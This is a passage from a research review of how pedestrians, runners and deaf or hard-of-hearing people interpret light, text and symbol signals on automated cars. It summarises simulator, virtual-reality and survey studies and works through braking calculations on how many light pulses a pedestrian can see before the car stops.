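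The 40 participants, all students aged 18 to 25, watched the clips on a large screen and pressed a key if they would cross. The car approached at 30 km/h and either kept that speed or braked to a stop. The light came on when the car was 2.5 or 5 seconds away. Each participant saw one design a week, so they would have less chance to compare designs or pick up a strategy.

The table shows the share of trials in which people did not cross, with 640 trials behind each figure.

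| | Car keeps its speed | Car brakes to a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Fast light (4 cycles per second) | 55% | 15% |
| Slow light (2 cycles per second) | 39% | 7% |
| Car 2.5 seconds away | 59% | 15% |
| Car 5 seconds away | 35% | 6% |

People were less willing to cross in front of a fast light, whether or not the car was braking. (The paper's abstract states the opposite, but its counts and conclusions support this.) The light's pattern mattered only when the car kept its speed. People then stayed at the kerb in 52% of trials with a flashing light and 42% with a sweeping one.

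Combining the features made a larger difference. With the car still travelling at 30 km/h, participants crossed in 31% of trials when the light was large, fast and flashing, and in 67% when it was small, slow and sweeping. When the car braked, they crossed in 84% to 94% of trials, depending on which of the eight designs it used. The light made the most difference when the car was not braking, which is also when a mistake is most dangerous.

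In interviews, more than half of the participants said the fast lights reminded them of police cars, ambulances and similar vehicles, whose lights and sirens speed up as a situation becomes more urgent. One driver recalled flashing their headlights rapidly to hurry the car in front.

Xiao and colleagues warn against overestimating these effects. When the car was not braking, phi, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, reached 0.16 for the light's animation speed and 0.24 for the time gap. Every car in the videos had an animated light, so it is unclear whether the fast light discouraged people or the slow one encouraged them. Even when the car was not supposed to yield, the clip ended with it stopping abruptly in front of the viewer, which may have made participants bolder than they would be on a street.

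"Fast" and "slow" also mean different things in different studies. The slow light in this experiment had two cycles per second, the same rate as the fast pulse in Leeds. The Leeds slow pulse took 2.5 seconds per cycle, five times as long, and people there associated it mostly with a car in automated mode. A pedestrian who sees a slowly pulsing car could therefore conclude that it is yielding or that it is just driving itself.

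Xiao and colleagues recommend that a car use a fast light when it won't yield, and a light that slows down with the car when it will. They have not tested the slowing light, because the light's speed was constant within each of their clips. Their participants hesitated longer when a braking car showed a fast light, which suggests that people notice when the light doesn't match the car's movement.

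### How many pulses a braking car has time for

A pedestrian has little time to read a rhythm. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) brakes at a steady 3 m/s², and its light starts to pulse once every two seconds (0.5 Hz) when the braking begins.

stopping time = speed ÷ deceleration = 13.9 ÷ 3 ≈ 4.6 seconds

stopping distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) = 13.9² ÷ 6 ≈ 32 metres

pulses before the car stops = 4.6 × 0.5 ≈ 2.3

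The light completes about two pulses before the car stops. By the end of the first pulse, the car has covered 22 of the 32 metres and slowed to 28 km/h. A pedestrian who waits for a second pulse to confirm the rhythm will see a car that has nearly stopped. The same calculation gives the following figures for the rhythms in the experiments.

| Light | Time for one cycle | Cycles before the car stops | Distance covered during the first cycle | Speed after the first cycle |
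|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band that fills up (Leeds) | 3 s | 1.5 | 28 m | 18 km/h |
| Slow pulse (Leeds) | 2.5 s | 1.9 | 25 m | 23 km/h |
| Pulse in the example | 2 s | 2.3 | 22 m | 28 km/h |
| Fast pulse (Leeds), slow light (Xiao and colleagues) | 0.5 s | 9.3 | 7 m | 45 km/h |
| Fast light (Xiao and colleagues) | 0.25 s | 18.5 | 3 m | 47 km/h |

A yielding car needs a light rhythm that people can recognise early in the braking. Only the faster rhythms allow that, but people tend to read them as a warning. A slow pulse has a calmer meaning, but the car's slowing is probably obvious by the time anyone can recognise the pulse.

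When the car braked, Xiao's participants took 1.4 to 1.6 seconds on average to decide, depending on the design. In that time, the slower light in the experiment completed about three cycles, but a light that pulsed every two seconds would not have completed one.

The number of pulses a pedestrian sees depends on the car's speed and braking. With gentler braking at 1.5 m/s², a car travelling at 50 km/h takes 9.3 seconds and 64 metres to stop, and the light pulses four or five times. A car travelling at 30 km/h that brakes at 3 m/s² stops in 2.8 seconds, before the light completes one and a half pulses. A car could start its signal before it brakes, but then people would see a yielding signal on a car still travelling at full speed.

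People can still use a pulsing light once they know what it means. Someone who has learned that any pulse means "yielding" only needs to notice that the light has started to pulse. Dey, Senan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multi-Modal eHMIs* that differences between designs matter less after people have learned them. The problem is greatest for people who have never seen the light before, and for those who have even less time than a pedestrian standing at the kerb.

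### Runners and an animated cyan band

*Running into Traffic* (Al-Taie, Goodge and colleagues, 2026) compared how people read a car's lights when walking and when running. The team, from the University of Glasgow and KAIST in South Korea, sent 24 participants outdoors in augmented-reality headsets, which showed them a life-size virtual car approaching a junction as they walked or ran towards it. The car stopped for them only some of the time. The University of Glasgow summarises the results in *Self-driving cars may need to adapt to share roads safely with runners* (2026).

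The car had either no display, a LightRing or a CyanBand. The LightRing was a ring of lights around the car that turned green when it was safe for the participant to continue and red when it was not. The CyanBand was an animated strip whose lights swept inwards when the car was slowing and outwards when it was accelerating.

Both walkers and runners found it easier to tell what the car would do when it had a display. Walkers found the CyanBand useful because they had time to slow down or stop and check the light against the car's braking. Runners wanted to keep their pace and seldom slowed as they reached the junction, and they struggled to process the CyanBand's animation in the short time they looked at it. Both groups read the LightRing much more quickly than the CyanBand.

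At 10 km/h, a runner covers nearly six metres during one two-second pulse, roughly the width of two narrow lanes. Someone walking at half that speed covers less than three metres and can stop more easily. The CyanBand also required people to tell an inward sweep from an outward one, and the 400 people in the online survey had found neither direction more intuitive.

The two displays differed in both colour and animation, so it would be too simple to conclude that colour works and movement doesn't. People also know red and green from decades of traffic lights, though a plain red light had still confused people in the Delft surveys. In this study participants saw both colours of the same ring on the same car, which makes the code easier to work out, and each had the junction to themselves.

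The runners collided with the virtual car three times, and the walkers never did. In two of the collisions, the runner had seen a red light that was easy to read but misjudged the car's speed and ran ahead anyway. Three collisions are too few to show whether one display is safer than another. Al-Taie, who runs himself, thinks runners are more willing to take a risk because slowing down and speeding up again takes effort.

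The team has proposed DualBeam, a design with two rows of lights around the car. An amber ring would mean that the car does not intend to yield, and a purple one that it does. They chose these colours because people can tell them apart quickly and they are less familiar than red and green. The system could also send a sound or vibration to a runner's earbuds or watch as a car approaches. But Bazilinskyy and colleagues suggested purple as one of the colours for "do not cross". If one manufacturer followed their advice and another adopted DualBeam, purple would mean "do not cross" on one car and "I intend to yield" on the other.

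## Simulator studies of learning a pulsing light

Pedestrians who misread a pulsing light at first may learn its meaning after a few encounters. Two experiments at the University of Leeds tested how quickly this happens. Both compared flashing headlights, which British drivers already use to let people go first, with a new signal, a cyan light band around the windscreen that pulsed once every 2.5 seconds. The researchers explained neither signal, so participants could learn them only by watching what the car did.

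The band was meant to show that the car was giving way, but people in the team's earlier matching test had mostly linked a slow pulse with automated mode.

### Crossing in front of the light band

In *Learning to interpret novel eHMI*, Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2022) had 40 people aged 19 to 34 cross a virtual road on foot. They used a walk-in simulator, a room nine metres by four where projectors show a street scene that responds to the participant's head movements. The study had a between-participant design, in which half the participants saw only the light band and half saw only flashing headlights, so nobody could work out what the band meant by comparing it with the headlights.

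In each trial, two cars approached along a single lane, and the participant could cross between them. The cars travelled at 25, 30 or 35 mph, two to five seconds apart. In half of the trials, the second car drove on at the same speed. In the other half, it began to brake 38.5 metres away and stopped 2.5 metres short of the participant. Half of the braking cars switched on their signal as they started to brake. A signal therefore always meant that the car would stop, but a car without one might stop too.

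Each participant completed three blocks of 48 trials, with the signal appearing in 12 trials per block. All the braking cars stopped over 36 metres, so the faster ones braked harder, at up to 3.4 m/s². Stopping took between 4.6 and 6.5 seconds.

Participants always crossed when the car braked. Most either crossed while it was still more than 42.5 metres away or waited until it had almost stopped. The light band barely changed this pattern, but flashing headlights led some people to cross while the car was still slowing down.

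The researchers measured how long people took to start walking after the first car had passed. On average, people set off 1.1 seconds earlier when a braking car flashed its headlights than when it braked without a signal. With the light band, they set off only 0.2 seconds earlier. The published times, averaged over all speeds and gaps, show how this changed during the session.

| Block | Light band group: no signal | Light band group: signal | Time saved | Headlights group: no signal | Headlights group: signal | Time saved |
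|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.62 s | 2.58 s | 0.04 s | 3.29 s | 1.86 s | 1.43 s |
| 2 | 2.60 s | 2.34 s | 0.26 s | 2.73 s | 1.84 s | 0.89 s |
| 3 | 2.34 s | 2.07 s | 0.27 s | 2.46 s | 1.51 s | 0.95 s |

The band made almost no difference in the first block and saved about a quarter of a second after that. Lee and colleagues conclude that people needed a block of 12 signals to learn what the band meant, whereas the headlights worked immediately. But a quarter of a second is a small gain on which to base that conclusion, and it varied a lot between participants. When the researchers tested each of the 12 combinations of speed and gap separately, the band had a clear effect in only one, compared with six for the headlights.

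Participants were also learning how the car moved. Both groups set off sooner as the session went on, even when the braking car gave no signal, which probably explains why the headlights' advantage shrank after the first block.

Headlights were also easier to see. In a fourth block, people pressed a button as soon as they noticed the signal. On average, they noticed the headlights when the car was 31 metres away and the band when it was 28 metres away. A car braking from 30 mph covers those 3 metres in about 0.3 seconds. The headlights saved people 0.9 seconds more than the band did, so visibility probably explains only part of their advantage. Lee and colleagues attribute much of the rest to familiarity. They caution that simulated lamps don't shine like real ones, so the distances may differ on a street.

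The signals helped most when the gap between cars was short. With a gap of five seconds at 30 mph, the second car is still about 67 metres away when the first one passes, and many people set off before any signal appears. With a gap of two seconds at 25 mph, the second car is already braking and signalling when the first one passes.

Neither signal changed how safe people felt, although the headlights had a large effect on when they crossed. On a scale from 1 to 4, the average safety ratings were 3.44 with the band and 3.30 without it, and 3.38 with the headlights and 3.36 without them. The researchers didn't report asking anyone what the band meant, so the only evidence that people understood it is that they crossed slightly earlier.

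### When the car slows for someone else

In the walk-in simulator, a car that signalled always stopped for the participant, but on a street a car may be slowing for a red light, a queue or another pedestrian. Lee, Sidorov and colleagues (2024), in *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?*, tested what happens when pedestrians can't be sure whether a car is stopping for them.

Thirty people with an average age of 25 wore virtual-reality headsets and stood beside a one-lane road. To their left, two cars were waiting at a red light 34 metres away. Two more cars approached from the right at 30 mph, 40 metres apart, and the first drove past to join the queue. The second car began to brake as the first one passed. It either stopped three metres short of the participant or drove past and joined the queue.

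The car gave the same signal regardless of why it was braking. Each participant completed one block of 30 trials with the light band, one with flashing headlights and one with no signal, in varying order. In each block, the car stopped for the participant in 24 trials and drove on to the queue in the other six, so someone who took the signal to mean "after you" would have been right 80% of the time.

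The car braked at 2.43 m/s² when stopping for the participant and at 1.52 m/s² when joining the queue.

| Time since braking began | Car stopping for the pedestrian | Car joining the queue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 40 m away, 48 km/h | 40 m away, 48 km/h |
| 1 s | 28 m away, 39 km/h | 27 m away, 43 km/h |
| 2 s | 18 m away, 31 km/h | 16 m away, 37 km/h |
| 3 s | 11 m away, 22 km/h | 7 m away, 32 km/h |

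After one second, the cars are almost level and differ in speed by only about 4 km/h. A pedestrian has to work out whether the car is slowing, whether it will stop before it reaches them, and whether it will wait while they cross. A signal that comes on with the brakes shows only that the car is slowing. Whether it will stop in time and wait depends on how hard it is braking and whether it has another reason to stop, such as the queue.

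The car joining the queue reaches the pedestrian's path after about 3.8 seconds, still travelling at 27 km/h. Someone walking at 1.4 m/s needs three seconds to cross the 4.2-metre lane, so they have less than a second to spare even if they leave at once. If they first spend one second studying the signal, they will still be in the road when the car arrives.

The researchers left out one participant, whom the car had hit in 17 of the 18 trials where it was joining the queue. The table covers the other 29 participants. Its first three rows are percentages of trials, and the last is a count.

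| | No signal | Light band | Flashing headlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed while the car was 6 to 39 m away and stopping for them | 21% | 21% | 34% |
| Crossed while the car was 6 to 39 m away and joining the queue | 11% | 7% | 17% |
| Crossed at any time when the car was joining the queue | 57% | 54% | 57% |
| Collisions, out of 174 trials with a car joining the queue | 2 | 1 | 11 |

Even without a signal, people were about twice as likely to cross at these middle distances when the car was stopping for them as when it was joining the queue, so they could partly tell its purpose from its movement. Flashing headlights made them more willing to cross in both situations. The flashing didn't raise the total number of people who crossed in front of a car joining the queue, but it led more of them to set off late, when the car was closer. On average, participants started walking 0.18 seconds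 after the gap opened if the car flashed its headlights, and 0.07 seconds after with the band or no signal.

The collisions suggest that a wrong signal can be more dangerous when it is familiar. They don't give a good estimate of how often this would happen, because all 14 involved only five people. Of the 11 collisions with flashing headlights, nine happened the first or second time in a block that a flashing car failed to stop, and none happened in the third block.

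People seem to have learned from these early mistakes. Over the 24 trials in which the flashing car did stop, participants began waiting longer before crossing. When the car was joining the queue, they learned to cross immediately or not at all. Lee and colleagues consider this a good outcome because people relied less on the headlights and went back to watching the car.

Participants showed less sign of learning the light band. They saw it on 24 cars that stopped for them, twice as many as in a block of the earlier experiment, but were no more likely to cross at the middle distances than with no signal. The false signals may have kept them from relying on the band, or the small gain in the walk-in simulator may have depended on a signal that was always right. Together, the two experiments don't establish that a dozen encounters are enough to learn a slow pulse.

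### Whether a short explanation helps

Pedestrians can also learn a signal from an explanation, which can cover things that are hard to pick up from a few encounters, such as when the car shows the signal, how far away it can detect people and how long it will wait. Someone may read a message like "you go first" correctly and still not know whether the car will move off before they finish crossing.

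*Directional Light-based External Human-Machine Interface with Onboarding* (2026) reports a virtual-reality experiment that measured the effect of a short explanation. The car had a cyan light strip along the bottom of its windscreen. The whole strip glowed faintly while the car drove on. When the car yielded, one segment brightened and moved along the strip towards the pedestrian's side.

Of the 30 participants, 15 first watched a three-minute video that explained the strip with pictures and a voice-over. The other 15 got no explanation. Everyone then met the car 16 times with the light and 16 times without it. In each condition, the car yielded eight times and drove past eight times. Participants pressed a button when they felt safe to cross, rather than walking.

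When the car yielded, people who had not seen the video pressed the button 0.48 seconds earlier with the light than without it, and people who had seen the video pressed it 1.35 seconds earlier. The video made no significant difference to how soon people pressed for a car without the light, so it seems to have taught them the signal rather than just made them bolder in general.

Untrained people also got faster with practice, but only part of this can be due to the light. Across all conditions, participants pressed the button about 0.11 seconds earlier with each additional encounter. The yielding car always braked at the same place and at the same rate, so they may have been learning its movement.

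After each encounter, participants rated how safe they felt and how much they trusted the car, from 1 to 7. Trained people felt safer with the light from the first encounter. For untrained people, it made no significant difference until the third. The researchers' statistical model gives the benefit of the light, in points on the safety scale, as follows:

benefit without training = −0.28 + 0.21 × encounter number

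benefit with training = 1.16 − 0.01 × encounter number

At the first encounter, the benefit is about −0.1 points for untrained people and 1.2 for trained people. By the eighth, it is larger for untrained people, at 1.4 points compared with 1.1. The researchers conclude that an explanation speeds up learning but isn't essential.

The benefit is the difference between the ratings of the car with the light and the car without it. According to the same model, untrained people's rating of the car with the light rose by 0.08 points per encounter, while their rating of the unlit car fell by 0.13. More than half of the growth in the benefit therefore came from people feeling less safe in front of the unlit car, which braked in exactly the same way.

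The video had a similar side effect. At the first encounter, trained people rated the unlit car about 0.7 points lower for safety than untrained people did, and the lit car about 0.5 points higher. Their trust ratings were almost one point lower for the unlit car and only about 0.2 points higher for the lit car. With 15 people in each group, these figures are rough, but they suggest that teaching people to expect a signal also makes them wary of cars that don't give one.

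Eisele and Petzoldt (2024) found the same effect with a simpler light in *Effects of a frontal brake light on pedestrians' willingness to cross*. In their study, 48 people in Germany watched videos of an approaching car and rated their willingness to cross from 1 to 10. One group saw a car with a magenta brake light on its front and read a few sentences explaining that it worked just like the brake lights on the back. The other group saw the same car without the light.

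People in the group with the brake light were more willing to cross when the car was braking with the light on, and less willing when it kept its speed with the light off. Being cautious in front of a car that won't stop is probably useful, but on a street where only some cars have the light, people might also wait unnecessarily for a braking car without one. Everyone who saw the light had read an explanation of it, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the explanation.

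*Learning a Simple Directional eHMI* (2026), a shorter account of the windscreen experiment, cautions against treating an earlier crossing as a safer one. The light never gave a false signal, and there was no other traffic. The design's main idea also remains untested. A light that points to one pedestrian is most useful when there are several, but each participant stood at the kerb alone.

### Whether the ambiguity disappears with practice

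People had to learn what brake lights and indicators mean, and they now use them without thinking. The same could happen with a light that signals yielding, and the misreadings in the first-encounter studies would then be temporary.

This view has some support. *External human–machine interfaces: Gimmick or necessity?* (De Winter and Dodou, 2022) reviews the arguments for and against external displays and cites several studies in which pedestrians got used to a new display after repeated encounters. The front brake light also shows that a signal can be explained very briefly if it resembles one people already know.

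Brake lights and indicators became easy to read partly because they look and work much the same on every car. De Winter and Dodou cite a count of 70 designs for external displays by mid-2019, with no agreed standard. Practice with one design could make another harder to read if the same colour or rhythm means something different in each.

A brake light also shows that the driver is already braking, whereas a yielding signal is a prediction, and the car may change its plan. Even a familiar, standardised signal loses its value if it is often wrong. Lee and colleagues cite research which found that drivers in Malaysia, where indicators are less reliable, paid more attention to how other cars moved than did drivers in Britain, who relied heavily on the indicators.

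Practice also doesn't help people who are seeing the signal for the first time, such as children or visitors from countries without such cars. Pedestrians, unlike drivers, don't have to pass a test on the rules of the road. The participants in these experiments were all adults, most of them young, and the oldest in the two Leeds experiments was 36.

Some researchers deliberately exclude people's first encounter with a signal from their results. In *Communicating Intent of Automated Vehicles to Pedestrians*, Habibovic, Malmsten Lundgren and colleagues (2018) tested a strip of light above a car's windscreen with nine people in Sweden. The strip could show four messages, from "I'm in automated mode" to "I'm about to start driving". After the participants had seen it once, the researchers explained and demonstrated it, then tested how well they understood it. The researchers found this familiarisation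 vital because people had no experience with the car or its lights, and they used a longer one in their next experiment. They also cut the four signals to three to make the strip easier to interpret. This is a reasonable way to study a signal that people already know, but it reveals little about how people understand one they have never seen.

Laboratory studies also pack learning into a short time. Participants in the walk-in simulator saw 12 signals in about 15 minutes, with nothing else to attend to. Someone who met such a car once a week would need almost three months to see as many, and would have time to forget between encounters. None of these experiments tested what people remembered on a later day. De Winter and Dodou also question whether people who are stressed or short of time would use what they had learned rather than fall back on what seems intuitive.

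The closest thing to long-term practice in their review is a trial at an airport, where 102 vehicles carried a front brake light for three and a half months. The 197 staff members surveyed were moderately positive. On a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (very often), they rated how often they had good experiences with the light at 3.35 and bad ones at 1.99. An airport favours learning because the same people see the same light on many vehicles every working day. The trial also measured only staff opinions of the light, not whether staff crossed more safely.

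Practice may not make up for a poor design either. Hochman, Parmet and Oron-Gilad (2020), in *Pedestrians’ Understanding of a Fully Autonomous Vehicle’s Intent to Stop*, showed students still pictures of a car with a sign on its roof and asked whether it was safe to cross. The signs used words or symbols, on a red or green background. Students disagreed with the signs less often as the session went on, but the improvement was about the same for every type, so they still misread the signs that were unclear at the start more often than the clearer ones.

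Hochman and colleagues counted any decision that differed from the sign as an error. Students made many of these errors by refusing to cross when a car only nine metres away showed a green sign. They saw only a still picture, so they could not check whether the car was slowing. Part of the apparent learning in this experiment may therefore be a growing readiness to do what the sign says.

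## An experiment that added text or symbols to the same light band

If pedestrians are slow to learn what a light means, a car could show the meaning next to the light. Researchers have mostly compared text with lights, which doesn't show how much difference adding text to a light makes. To measure that, they have to keep the light the same and change only what appears beside it.

In *Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface*, Xu, Hajiseyedjavadi and colleagues (2026) ran a virtual reality experiment that added text or symbols to the same light band. They tested 16 deaf or hard-of-hearing people and 16 hearing people to find out which displays work for people who may not hear a car coming, a group that earlier research on external displays had ignored.

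### One light in three versions

To choose the designs, the researchers held online focus groups with six deaf or hard-of-hearing people and six others, including researchers and a car-interface designer. A facilitator introduced six designs with pictures and short videos, and the participants ranked them. The light bar came first with an average rank of 2.25, followed by text (2.50) and a symbol (2.58). A light that pointed at the pedestrian came last. The light bar may have ranked well because the facilitator had just explained it.

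The groups wanted a display to show clearly whether a car is slowing or has stopped. They didn't want the car to tell people to cross. They also asked for several visual signals at once, so that a dyslexic person could rely on the light and a colour-blind person on the words or the picture.

The car in the experiment was empty and had a light strip low on its bumper and a screen on its grille. A round cyan lamp at the top of the windscreen showed that it was driving itself. The strip stayed dark until the car began to yield. The table shows what participants then saw.

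| Version | While the car slows | Once the car has stopped |
|---|---|---|
| No signal | Strip and screen dark | Strip and screen dark |
| Light | Strip pulses in cyan, slowing from once a second (1 Hz) to once every two seconds (0.5 Hz) | Strip stays lit |
| Light and text | Same strip, with the word SLOWING | Same strip, with the word STOPPED |
| Light and symbol | Same strip, with a standing figure | Same strip, with a walking figure |

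The words and figures were also cyan. Participants saw each version with and without a recorded voice, which announced that the car was decelerating and then that it had stopped.

Participants wore a headset and walked on a platform that let them move through the virtual street. Nine cars with drivers and one automated car passed at 40 to 50 km/h. The researchers told them that either kind might stop, but only the automated car ever did. Each participant crossed twice in each of the eight conditions, for a total of 512 crossings.

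### What the words and figures changed

The table gives the averages for all 32 participants.

| Measure | No signal | Light | Light and text | Light and symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.30 | 3.78 | 4.30 | 4.25 |
| Usefulness (−2 to 2) | 0.45 | 1.06 | 1.51 | 1.48 |
| Satisfaction (−2 to 2) | 0.19 | 0.86 | 1.36 | 1.27 |
| Perceived safety (−3 to 3) | 0.27 | 1.30 | 2.12 | 2.01 |
| Time from start of braking to stepping out | 7.10 s | 6.36 s | 6.03 s | 6.09 s |
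| Average rank (1 is best) | 3.88 | 2.81 | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| Participants who ranked it first | 0 | 1 | 12 | 19 |

On all four rating scales, the light alone scored significantly higher than no signal, and adding text or a symbol raised the scores significantly again. Adding text raised trust about as much as the light alone had. Text and symbols did about equally well. More people ranked the symbol first, but the text had the same average rank because almost everyone who didn't rank the text first ranked it second.

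The additions made less difference to when people crossed. People crossed 0.74 seconds earlier with the light alone than with no signal. Compared with the light alone, adding the word made them cross 0.33 seconds earlier and adding the figure 0.27 seconds earlier, but neither difference was statistically significant. The versions also didn't differ clearly in how often people stepped out before the car had fully stopped. Nobody was hit, but the car always stopped, so accidents were unlikely.

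The researchers found no significant effect on understanding either. They measured it with part of a standard questionnaire on trust in automation, and even the dark car scored about as well as the cars with words. Participants rated their own understanding and didn't have to say what a signal meant, so the experiment didn't measure comprehension directly. The researchers estimated mental effort from changes in pupil size and found no clear difference between the versions.

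The order of the trials may explain some of these null results. Every participant saw every version, in varying order, so anyone who had seen SLOWING next to the pulsing strip already knew what the pulse meant when they later saw it alone. The voice also explained the light in half of the crossings with the plain strip. Because many participants had already learned what the plain light meant, the experiment probably underestimates what a word adds at a first encounter. The preference ratings could be too high, since people who compare several versions may favour the one that shows the most.

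### Where people looked

The eye tracker recorded where participants looked once the car was within 20 metres. With no voice, they looked at the light strip for an average of 0.86 seconds when it was shown on its own, but only about 0.2 seconds when a word or figure was also showing. They looked at the active screen for about 1.9 seconds, twice as long as at the dark one. They looked at the car as a whole for 4.7 seconds with no signal, 3.8 with text and 3.7 with a symbol.

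Xu and colleagues suggest that the words and figures held people's attention because they were clearer than the light. But people also have to look straight at a word to read it, however clear it is. In *Should an external human-machine interface flash or just show text?*, Eisma, van Gent and de Winter (2023) tracked the eyes of 23 people watching animated cars with a flashing light, a text message or no display. The light drew people's gaze briefly, while the text held it for longer. People responded about equally fast with the light and the text, and more slowly with no display.

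The two kinds of signal may therefore work best at different distances. In the recordings from the virtual street, people tended to look at the light while the car was far away and at the word or figure as the car came closer. Xiao and colleagues also argue that text is a poor warning when a car is some way off, because people have to focus on the text to understand it.

People may have looked at the car for less time because they decided sooner, or because they read the screen instead of checking the car's speed. The experiment can't show which, because the word on the screen was always accurate.

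### What participants said about each version

In interviews, 25 of the 32 participants spoke well of the light, often because they could see it from a distance. But eight said they couldn't understand it, and four said they "had to guess the meaning of the light". Eight worried that other people might misread it. One participant knew that the light showed what the car was doing, but she still wanted to know "what it wants me to do".

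Thirty participants liked the light with text, calling it clear and reassuring. Eight raised problems with the words, such as being hard to read from far away. One deaf participant pointed out that English is not the preferred language of some people who sign. Three participants thought the light would have been enough without the text, and one thought the light was unnecessary.

The symbol divided participants more, even though they ranked it first most often. Twenty-four participants liked it, partly because children and people who can't read English could use it. But 19 also criticised it, and 14 found it unclear, especially the standing figure. Seven said it was harder to understand than text.

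Seven participants saw the walking figure as a traffic sign and took it as advice to cross. The researchers wanted the figures to describe the car, and had left out the shapes and colours of real signs to avoid this confusion. They recommend the light with text as a starting point and advise against symbols that look like traffic signs, unless the public first learns what the displays mean or the rules change.

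### How a word settles what a light leaves open

A word or figure could help a pedestrian at several points between noticing a light and stepping off the kerb.

Pedestrians first have to realise that the light is a message. A pulsing strip could be a sensor or decoration, as one participant suggested, but lit words are hard to mistake for anything but a message. The experiment can't show how much this helps, because its participants knew they were evaluating displays. It probably helps more on a street, where people in earlier studies mistook lights for sensors or police lights.

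The pedestrian then has to work out what the light means. A cyan pulse might mean that the car is driving itself, has noticed someone, is slowing down or is about to move off. The word SLOWING rules out the other meanings. The interviews support the idea that text helps here, since several people had to guess what the light meant and most found the text clear, but the questionnaire on understanding does not support it.

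The text also clarified the recorded voice for two participants who use sign language, even though the spoken and written messages weren't quite the same. They could hear a sound but couldn't make out the words. When the screen showed STOPPED, they could match the sound to the word. One said, "I could hear that it said stopped and that helped me go."

The pedestrian also has to notice when the car's state changes. With the light alone, the only sign that the car has stopped is that the strip no longer dims. At 0.5 Hz, a strip that has just brightened would normally start to dim again within about a second, so the pedestrian has to wait at least that long to be sure that the pulsing has stopped. The text changes from SLOWING to STOPPED at once. The slowing of the pulse while the car brakes is even harder to see. If a car braked from 50 km/h to a stop in 4.6 seconds while its pulse slowed evenly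 from 1 Hz to 0.5 Hz, the strip would pulse only about three times.

All 32 participants noticed that the displays changed when the car stopped, and 19 said they valued this. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend showing the change clearly. But every display in the experiment changed at the same point, so the results don't show how much of the benefit came from the change and how much from the words. To find out, researchers would have to test a word that stayed the same throughout.

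Xu and colleagues tested the light by itself because it had come out best in the focus groups, but they did not test text or symbols alone. Their results show that adding a word improved people's ratings of the light, but not whether the light still contributed anything once the word was there. Testing that would require a version with text but no light.

A pedestrian can't tell from the word SLOWING whether the car is stopping for them or joining a queue further on. In *Should automated vehicles communicate their state or intent?* (2024), pedestrians saw displays that showed either the car's current state or its intention. When a car slowed and its state display came on, they repeatedly took this to mean that it would yield. A word like SLOWING also describes a state, so it could cause the same mistake.

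In *Exploring the Impacts of Background Noise on Auditory Stimuli of Audio-Visual eHMIs*, a companion study with the same light, Xu, Hajiseyedjavadi and colleagues (2026) replaced SLOWING with STOPPING. STOPPING indicates that the car will come to a halt as well as slow down, much like VEHICLE STOPS, which did well in the large survey of text messages. But nobody has compared SLOWING with STOPPING on the same light, and a car that shows STOPPING and then drives on misleads the pedestrian.

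Other designers have marked the change by telling the pedestrian what to do. The display in *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles* shows a red pedestrian while the car drives. While the car slows to yield, the display shows a black hand on an amber square, which means wait a few more seconds. Once the car has stopped, a green pedestrian appears with the French words for "please cross", and lights draw a crosswalk on the road. These signals leave little doubt about when to cross, but they are the kind of instruction that the British focus groups had rejected.

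Teaching people the signal in advance can also make an abstract light clear. In *Directional Light-based External Human-Machine Interface with Onboarding*, a three-minute video almost tripled the time that a light strip saved. But unlike a word on the car, which anyone who can read the language can use, an explanation helps only the people who have seen it.

### Whether the results apply to other pedestrians

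Half of the participants in the main experiment could hear normally, and the other half were deaf or hard of hearing. Overall, the two groups gave similar ratings. The table shows how safe each group felt, on the scale from −3 to 3.

| Group | No signal | Light | Light and text | Light and symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | 0.60 | 1.63 | 2.38 | 1.95 |
| Deaf or hard of hearing | −0.07 | 0.96 | 1.87 | 2.07 |

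With the light alone, average ratings of how safe people felt rose by 1.03 points in both the hearing group and the deaf and hard-of-hearing group. Xu and colleagues report that the gain was statistically significant only in the hearing group, but this is weak evidence that the light affected the groups differently.

Hearing participants and deaf and hard-of-hearing participants may have differed slightly in which addition they preferred. Hearing participants felt safest with text, while deaf and hard-of-hearing participants felt slightly safer with the symbol than with text. Usefulness ratings followed the same pattern. For hearing participants, the symbol's advantage over the plain light was not significant for either perceived safety or usefulness.

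Deaf and hard-of-hearing participants also looked at the car for longer than hearing participants, 4.95 seconds on average compared with 3.32. The researchers attributed this to caution, and two people in this group said they checked everything before crossing. But the group was 20 years older on average (46 compared with 26), so the experiment can't separate the effects of age and hearing.

Losing the driver may also matter more to deaf pedestrians. Xu and colleagues cite a field study in which deaf and hard-of-hearing people tried to make eye contact with drivers and used hand gestures to get them to slow down. They can't do this with an empty car, so a display may be more useful to them than to someone who mainly watches the car's speed.

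The companion study found a larger, significant difference between how its 25 hearing and 11 deaf or hard-of-hearing participants experienced crossing. Every yielding car showed the same light and text, but loud street noise made crossing worse, and an added bell or spoken message made it better.

Both groups preferred a light with a word or figure to the light alone, and this is the finding most likely to apply elsewhere. Neither study shows that text improves on a plain light by the same amount for everyone. The effect could vary with age, first language and how easily people hear traffic. Both studies took place in Britain, where most people can read an English word on a car.

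### A signal lamp added to a pulsing band in Munich

The added signal can also be abstract. *Go Ahead, Please!* (2022) describes a Wizard-of-Oz test at the Technical University of Munich, in which 30 people, mostly students, met a BMW whose driver and co-driver sat hidden under seat covers. The researchers told the participants they were helping to test GPS tracking. Each participant met the car 12 times on a private site that other vehicles and pedestrians also used.

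The car had a cyan light band under the windscreen, along the bonnet and the edge of the roof. In the intention-based version, the whole band pulsed slowly, meaning "I'm letting you go ahead". In the perception-based version, a short section lit up and followed the pedestrian, meaning "I saw you". The combined version kept the pulsing band and added a signal lamp at the top of the windscreen, which shone straight at the pedestrian to show that the car had seen them.

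The display came on as the car began to brake, and the researchers measured how long people then took to step out. In interviews afterwards, they asked which displays people had noticed, then explained all three and asked which were easiest and hardest to understand. They excluded one participant who had paid no attention to the traffic.

| | No display | Pulsing band | Section that follows the pedestrian | Pulsing band and signal lamp |
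|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time before stepping out | 2.30 s | 1.41 s | 1.71 s | 1.54 s |
| People who noticed it | – | 27 | 27 | 13 (the lamp) |
| People who found it easiest to understand | – | 13 | 13 | 3 |
| People who found it hardest to understand | – | 6 | 10 | 11 |

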